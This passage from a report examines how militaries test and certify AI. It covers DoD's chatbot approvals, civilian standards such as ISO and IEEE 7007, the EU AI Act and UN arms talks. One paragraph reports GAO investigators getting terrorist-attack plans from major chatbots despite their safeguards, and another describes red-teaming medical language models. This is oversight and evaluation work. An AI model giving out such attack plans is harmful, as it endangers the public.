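- **Safety case.** Traditionally, engineers start with a limit that someone else has set and argue that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework describes a target based on a safety case, so the argument helps to set the limit that it is supposed to meet.
- **Red-teaming.** In computer security, this means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Such an exercise doesn't show how the model performs in any particular military job.

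A general test has the same weakness. A high score on a set of puzzles, for example, is poor evidence that a model can pick out a missile battery. The FAA, by contrast, certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West say Task Force Lima, DoD's study group on generative AI, mistakenly looked at general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice.

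The point about words is convincing, and confusion over them could do practical harm. An official who reads "safety case" in a vendor's document may assume that it contains a hazard analysis for the intended use. The claim that a strict military threshold is being displaced is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but the current edition sets no upper limit on risk. Few military risk limits came from the kind of public debate that Starr wanted. The paper takes most of its evidence from company frameworks and government announcements, and it doesn't identify a DoD programme that replaced its own numerical limit with a company's.

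### What DoD tested before it deployed chatbots

General-purpose models are a good test of the argument, because DoD has bought them quickly and in large numbers. In July 2025, it signed "other transaction agreements" worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. These agreements are mostly exempt from the usual contracting rules, and GAO has found that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

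DoD's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The vendors had evaluated their models extensively. The main AI companies publish reports with their major models that give scores on general benchmarks and describe attempts to misuse the models. These evaluations are useful, but they mostly cover what a model can do for the public and what it refuses to do, and rarely whether it summarises an Army maintenance manual correctly.

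DoD also did its own testing. It approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to launch in early July, so the vendor's timetable didn't determine when DoD approved it. But security testing normally checks whether data can leak or an attacker can get in. A chatbot can pass and still give a mechanic the wrong tightening torque. DoD has not published a pass mark for the accuracy of the models on GenAI.mil.

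DoD has sometimes red-teamed models for a stated use, with the people who would do the work. In a pilot that its AI office announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on military medical tasks and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Testing this way answers part of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint.

An outside check gives a good reason not to rely on vendors alone. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that GAO investigators obtained such plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the companies' safeguards. The result concerns misuse and is little evidence of how well the models draft supply plans, but it shows that an independent tester can find failures in a product whose maker has already tested it for similar ones.

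DoD has had few ready-made alternatives. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI did not yet exist. NIST has since launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to keep their test data from the vendor and make it as close to real use as possible, but the guidance exempts national security systems.

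Better evidence needn't be very expensive. If an office draws 299 questions at random from its real work and the model answers all of them correctly, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1%. A few experts could prepare that test in a week or two. Maven, the department's older image-analysis programme, has moved towards better evidence since its early contracts, which lacked the requirements officials needed to hold vendors to account. Officials now add performance requirements and have used small contracts to try out several vendors before spending more.

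There is little evidence that DoD lowered an existing bar for unclassified office work, because it had no settled standard for chatbots. The vendor's tests fill a gap that DoD has only partly filled. This gap matters more if a tool's job changes. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Maven began as a way to analyse video and that operators later adapted it for targeting. A chatbot that DoD approved for summarising documents could change roles in the same way, and its earlier test results would not cover the new job.

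### What the Air Force's advisers concluded

The National Academies committee thought that the Air Force had a lot to learn from industry. In its summary, the National Academies study warned that the service could not successfully build AI into its systems without much better testing. The committee compared the two sides:

| | Successful companies | Air Force, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Organised early, so that engineers can easily build training sets | Easier to find than before, but with little rigour in building and tracking datasets |
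| Requirements | Based on a use, and divided into parts that engineers can test | Written without considering how to test them |
| Computing | Secure and built to grow | Bought piecemeal |
| Simulation | Large-scale, and supported by vehicles in use | Piecemeal and hard to expand |

The committee also followed an imaginary AI tool through the Air Force's existing process. The tool passes its tests and goes to an operational unit, where nobody has the training or equipment to monitor it, retrain it or certify the new version. A company with a fleet of cars would do all three continuously.

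But the committee did not recommend copying industry. It described commercial AI testing as "still very much a field under development" and said the Air Force couldn't use commercial tools unmodified. Many of these tools rely on a fast, constant connection to a data centre, which a unit near the front may not have. Aircraft also have tight limits on weight and power.

Instead, the committee recommended ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions, as a "starting point" for the Air Force's own methods. The report was then a draft, and ISO and IEC published it in 2024. As a technical report, it offers guidance but no requirements, so on the four levels of spillover it could supply terms and methods but not an acceptance threshold. The committee also wanted the Air Force to adopt the core of NIST's AI risk framework and to lean towards caution until it had more experience.

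The study is good evidence about the Air Force's own weaknesses, since Air Force test leaders described many of them to the committee. It is weaker evidence about how well industry performs, because much of its account of driverless-car testing came from a presentation by NVIDIA, which sells technology to that industry.

### The case for a standard that partly fits

Civilian fleets get a vast amount of ordinary use, which militaries can't easily match. Some driverless-car systems save data whenever the human driver and the AI disagree, so engineers can find rare mistakes without storing data from every mile. An air force with a few dozen drones may fly them for years without recording as many surprises, and in peacetime it won't see many of the ones that matter most.

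Much of that civilian experience applies to military trucks, which also have to handle rain on a lens, a failing sensor or a child running into the road. If the Marine Corps ignored a supplier's record on these problems because it came from Texas highways, it would have to spend its limited test time finding the same faults again. It would do better to check that the record still applies to its own vehicle and spend most of the time on jamming, decoys and mud.

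A standard that fits only partly also gives an office a starting point, as ISO 34503 would for a supply truck on a contested route. Without a standard, an office with a 30-day deadline might write nothing down.

Borrowing a civilian test risks lowering the bar when it replaces other testing. Perry's 1994 memo encouraged this for some development testing and inspection, and today's preference for commercial products encourages it too. Britain avoided the problem with the C-130J transport by also paying for its own analysis of the software.

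## Can civilian standards spread military AI norms between countries?

Britain could pay for its own analysis of the C-130J's software because it was buying the aircraft, but no government can do the same with a rival's weapons. American and Chinese forces will test AI in similar ways only if both choose to. Some experts in both countries hope that civilian standards could give them a shared basis for doing so.

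### Twenty-two practices from unofficial talks

The clearest proposal came from a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security, describes how American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years on a white paper about testing military AI.

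The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), has 22 recommendations. It recommends that testers use data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, retest a system before it moves to a different environment, and specify "negligible limits" for the AI's errors if a weapon uses generative AI. It also recommends that states publish parts of their testing process and consider common standards for investigating serious accidents.

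One recommendation is that governments should "coordinate their efforts with civilian standards, tools, and documentation" and draw on the work of ISO/IEC, IEEE and similar bodies. CNAS includes this recommendation in its summary but omits the names of the bodies. Even the full version doesn't name a particular standard, so an American and a Chinese test office could both follow it and use entirely different standards.

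Chinese experts helped write the list, so the idea is hard to dismiss as purely Western. But the list is much weaker evidence of what either government will do. The experts recommended "caution, pause, and review" until states have more experience with military AI, whereas DoD, in its January 2026 strategy, treats slowness as the bigger risk.

### Cihon's argument and its limits

Cihon's broader 2019 case, about civilian AI, separates standards that companies want to follow from standards they are tempted to break. A phone is more useful if it can call every other phone, so makers gain from a common standard and nobody has to enforce it. A pollution limit costs the factory that obeys it and mostly benefits other people, so somebody has to check that factories comply.

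Armies have more reason to adopt some AI tests than others. An army wants its drones not to attack its own trucks, whatever its rival does, so it would gladly copy a good test for that. A test of whether the drone mistakes a foreign farmer's truck for a missile launcher mostly protects other people, and skipping it might put the drone into service months earlier. Civilian standards are therefore likely to spread first for tests that protect an army's own forces.

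Outside pressure can also make companies adopt costly standards. By 2017, companies around the world held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, although certifying one facility can cost more than $100,000. They paid because the certificate improved their reputation, notably with regulators.

Much of that pressure disappears when the customer is an army. Cihon's argument relies partly on a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that generally requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. But that agreement doesn't cover the specifications governments write for their own purchases, and the WTO's separate agreement on procurement lets members exempt weapons, so an army can ignore ISO's AI standards without breaking trade rules.

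Cihon's point about trust applies better to militaries. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about how it works without publishing its models. An armed force could do the same by publicly committing to a standard for its test methods.

Later critics of governing AI through standards have often objected to who sets them. In 2021, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the EU's draft AI Act would leave value judgements to private standards bodies under little democratic control. They were analysing EU law rather than answering Cihon, but their criticism would apply even more strongly to weapons.

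### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU kept the approach in the final Act. The European committee JTC 21 is writing standards for it, and companies that follow the approved versions will be legally presumed to comply. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The word "exclusively" matters a great deal for products with two markets. Suppose a company makes software that finds people in drone footage:

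| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the software only to armies | No |
| An army uses civilian software for purely military work | Not to that use |
| The company sells the same software to armies and border police | Yes, the company must comply, though armies stay free to use the software as they like |
| Border police borrow an army's military version | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |

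In the third row, the army may get software that meets the EU's standards without asking for that, because the company would probably rather keep one set of test records than two. Those records would cover police work at a border but not the selection of targets.

European defence officials are at least watching the civilian committee, JTC 21. The European Defence Agency's non-binding white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes it in the chapter on standards.

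### Committees that exclude the military

Some standards bodies exclude military uses from their work. The scope of ISO's robotics committee is robotics "excluding toys and military applications". The committee has published 34 standards, and 33 countries take part in its work. An ISO working draft on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots also excludes defence and military uses. National committees adopt the exclusion too. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, repeats it word for word and adopts the resulting standards without writing any of its own.

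This limits only what the committee writes, so an army could still require an ISO robot standard for a machine that loads shells. But the committee hasn't considered the hazards of live ammunition, and it has no duty to revise the standard if it works badly in a gun turret.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) noted the same exclusion in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. They also pointed out that many existing standards are not used by any regulator, so even a committee that agreed to cover weapons might produce a standard that goes unused.

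The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI does not exclude military uses from its scope, and both China and the United States are members. Its general standards on terms, risk and testing are therefore a more plausible way for norms to spread between rival armed forces than any standard written for robots.

### Where civilian texts have already crossed borders

Outside the United States, armed forces have borrowed a good deal from civilian rules, though little of it concerns AI.

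| Military text | Civilian source | Level of spillover | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's AQAP-2110, on quality | ISO 9001 | Contract requirement | The whole standard, with NATO additions |
| China's GJB 9001C, on quality | ISO 9001, through China's civilian version | Contract requirement | The whole standard, with military additions |
| NATO's STANAG 4671, on drones | European rules for small civil aeroplanes | Acceptance threshold, for flight safety only | The layout of the rules and a limit on failures |
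| Britain's Defence Standard 00-056, on safety | British health and safety law | Acceptance threshold | The "reasonably practicable" test |
| Britain's JSP 936, on AI | No clear civilian source | Term, from a military standard | "Programmable Elements" |

NATO's policy is to use suitable civilian standards where practicable and to write its own where none is suitable. For quality management, it now uses ISO 9001, which descends partly from NATO's own 1968 requirements. NATO has put back a government representative's right of access to the supplier's plant, which ISO 9001 lacks.

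China's 2017 Standardization Law likewise commits the state to promoting civilian standards in the armed forces and to turning suitable military standards into civilian ones. The quality standard is good evidence that this works in practice. The armed forces publish few of their other standards, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese military AI contracts cite civilian standards too.

Arms makers in NATO countries and in China already work to the same civilian standard, ISO 9001, as a condition of their contracts, though no treaty required it. This is probably the best evidence that a civilian standard can reach rival armed forces, but it also suggests why such a standard may achieve less than hoped. ISO 9001 spread because every country benefits from well-run factories. It sets no limit on what a weapon may do, and there is little sign that it has made either side trust the other's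 weapons more.

NATO went further with STANAG 4671, its rules for fixed-wing military drones heavier than 150 kg that share airspace with other aircraft. The paragraphs keep the numbering of the civilian rules, a clear sign of copying. For example, the rule on system failures is number 1309 in both texts. STANAG 4671 limits catastrophic failures to about one in a million flight hours, the same limit as for the simplest civil aeroplanes and a thousand times looser than for airliners.

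This is a civilian acceptance threshold in a military agreement between many countries, but it concerns only whether the drone stays safely in the air. The first edition excluded weapons release and "non-deterministic" flight, in which the crew can't predict what the drone will do. The second exclusion might well cover an AI pilot. Each ally also decides whether to apply a NATO standard and can attach reservations.

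### Britain's coal-mine test

Britain took its main test of acceptable risk from civilian law rather than from a standard. In 1949, a court hearing a case about a miner killed by a rock fall asked whether the mine's owner had done what was "reasonably practicable". Under that test, an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and Defence Standard 00-056 now applies the test to military equipment.

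A supplier that reaches a fixed failure rate can still fail this test if it has ignored a cheap improvement. This makes the test stricter in one respect than MIL-STD-882E, under which an official can simply accept the risk. But the test mostly protects crews and bystanders, and does little to establish whether an attack on a chosen target is right.

The UK Ministry of Defence lets projects adapt its safety standard to their needs. Its revised guidance, *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 2 Issue 6*, added a general matrix for tailoring the requirements and recording compliance. How much of the standard a supplier must follow therefore depends on the contract.

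*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the UK Ministry of Defence's "principal policy framework" for AI. Its clearest link to another standard is to a military one, Defence Standard 00-056, from which it takes the term "Programmable Elements" to define the software it covers. Civilian safety law may influence British military AI indirectly, because Defence Standard 00-056 includes the coal-mine test.

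Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, reviewed the policy's requirements one by one and examined the practical challenges of applying them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that the requirements can have little effect on purchasing unless buyers are capable enough to apply them. It adds that much of Britain's AI talent works in firms that developed around civilian markets, while the ministry's ten largest suppliers receive 39% of its procurement budget.

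Even a purchase from a close ally can come without the evidence needed to certify its software. In 1995 Britain ordered eight Chinook helicopters from Boeing, but the contract didn't secure the software evidence that British certifiers needed to show that the cockpit software was safe. After delivery in 2001, the helicopters could fly only in clear weather, and they spent years in storage before the defence ministry paid to replace much of the cockpit equipment. The same problem may well arise when a military buys a neural network from an ally.

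### IEEE and the UN weapons talks

Brazil has tried to bring a civilian standard, IEEE 7007, directly into arms talks. IEEE (2021) describes it as a set of concepts, definitions and axioms for designing ethically driven robots. Engineers call such a set an ontology. In a hypothetical example, an ontology might define "operator" and "override" and add a rule that every override has an operator. Software could then flag an accident report that records an override but no operator.

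At the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Brazil proposed using the standard to build confidence between countries. It submitted papers in 2024 and 2025, the second of which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) call Brazil a "consistent champion" of the standard. They note that the AI standards of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, don't address military uses.

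Prestes and Houghtaling (2025) report in *Beyond Industry* that people have cited IEEE 7007 well outside the usual technical settings. Edson Prestes, a Brazilian roboticist, chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral source. Brazil's papers show that a government can bring a civilian standard into arms talks, but not that any armed force has used it.

A shared vocabulary could still be more useful between countries than within one. *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) describes a problem that a speaker from Tsinghua University raised at a March 2025 conference on military AI held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In unofficial talks between China and the United States, a single Chinese term covered both "AI safety" and "AI security". Two sides could therefore agree that AI must be "safe" while one means preventing accidents and the other means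 keeping out hackers. The delegations also understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently.

IEEE has also worked on defence more directly. In 2024 one of its research groups divided the life of a military AI system into nine stages, from before development to retirement, and identified where people make decisions. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) bases a set of recommended practices on these stages. The project involved 47 experts, and its team included a researcher from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. So far, researchers have borrowed this method from other researchers, and the IEEE document is a report rather than a standard.

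The UN has mostly kept civilian and military AI apart. The General Assembly deliberately left the military out of the two AI resolutions it passed in early and mid-2024, then adopted its first resolution on military AI that December. At UNIDIR's conference, a speaker said that governing new technology requires technical standards, norms, training and inclusive forums. But in *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger still list basic questions for later meetings, including how reliable a military AI system must be before it is deployed and how to turn validation requirements into procurement standards.

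Many governments want law as well. A working paper in the CCW (2022) talks treated sharing national policy standards as a voluntary measure that could build confidence. In November 2025, more than 40 states, including Brazil, used a joint paper for the CCW (2025) meeting to back a draft text as a basis for negotiations. The United States, China and Russia were not among them. Brazil wrote in its own paper for the meeting that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was gaining support as a central idea. A technical standard might help test whether an operator has time to intervene, but it can't determine which decisions a person must make.

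Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, are more critical of all these forums. They found that efforts to define AI weapons at the UN, in track 2 talks and at a separate series of intergovernmental summits had "struggled to yield useful standards". They blame this partly on a shortage of technical experts among the participants. Standards committees have many such experts, which is a fair argument for involving them.

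### Who gets a vote

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, examined JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that more than half of its members came from companies or consultancies. Cihon accepts that technical reasoning doesn't lead to a single answer and that different versions of a standard favour different parties. For example, a drone maker could sincerely prefer a test that its own drone passes.

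Powerful states also have more engineers to send to negotiations. Afina and Mannsperger report a warning that countries left out have both a motive and a good reason to contest the result later.

ISO's voting rules offer some protection because no single country can veto a draft standard. Broadly, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. If all 33 members of the robotics committee voted, it would take at least nine votes against a draft to block it. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Small countries may therefore have more influence on an ISO committee than in the arms talks, provided they can afford to send someone.

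Rivalry between countries can still disrupt standards work. In May 2019, after the US government restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, IEEE briefly barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. American companies weren't sure what they could legally discuss in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and the US Commerce Department issued a rule in June 2020 to clarify this. Those meetings were about civilian technology, and an openly military standard would be much more exposed to such disputes.

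### What a test can tell a lawyer

If a standard came with a certificate, commanders might treat the certificate as permission to attack, even though testing can't provide the weighing of civilian harm that humanitarian law requires. Afina and Mannsperger report a related point from two specialists at Johns Hopkins University, that an assurance process can be used to measure a system against any requirements, including harmful ones.

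The 2024 model practices call, more modestly, for tests that let lawyers assess whether a weapon complies with the law. For example, a common test might show that a weapon mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier once in 1,000 encounters at noon and once in 20 at dusk (these figures are invented). A lawyer could then advise against using the weapon at dusk, or at any time where ambulances are common. The standard would set how testers measure and report the errors, but the lawyer would still decide what they mean under the law.

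This would help most if allies used the same test. Lawyers in two countries could then work from the same figures even if they disagreed about the law.

### Promises about secret programmes

Checking whether a rival follows a standard is much harder. Afina and Mannsperger explain that nuclear work leaves physical traces outsiders can detect, while AI leaves nothing comparable. A drone that behaves intelligently may contain no AI, and outsiders can't tell what the chips in a building are running just by seeing them. Secrecy can keep even a country's own investigators from seeing the source code. A government could therefore claim to follow an ISO standard without running the tests, and it probably wouldn't be caught.

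Supporters can reply that some standards don't need policing, because an army has its own reasons to stop its drones attacking its own side. For other standards, the model practices suggest that states consider publishing their criteria for deciding how thoroughly to test, where national security allows. The United States already publishes Directive 3000.09 and its testing guidebooks. Foreign experts can check whether a published method could catch a serious fault, although publication doesn't prove that anyone uses the method.

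Civilian laboratories also check that they measure in the same way by testing identical samples and comparing the results. It might be worth having American and Chinese testers do the same with a commercial drone that neither side regards as secret. If one team found ten times as many errors as the other, both would learn that their methods differ before relying on each other's claims. The exercise would check only whether both sides know how to run the test, and either could still leave its secret weapons untested.
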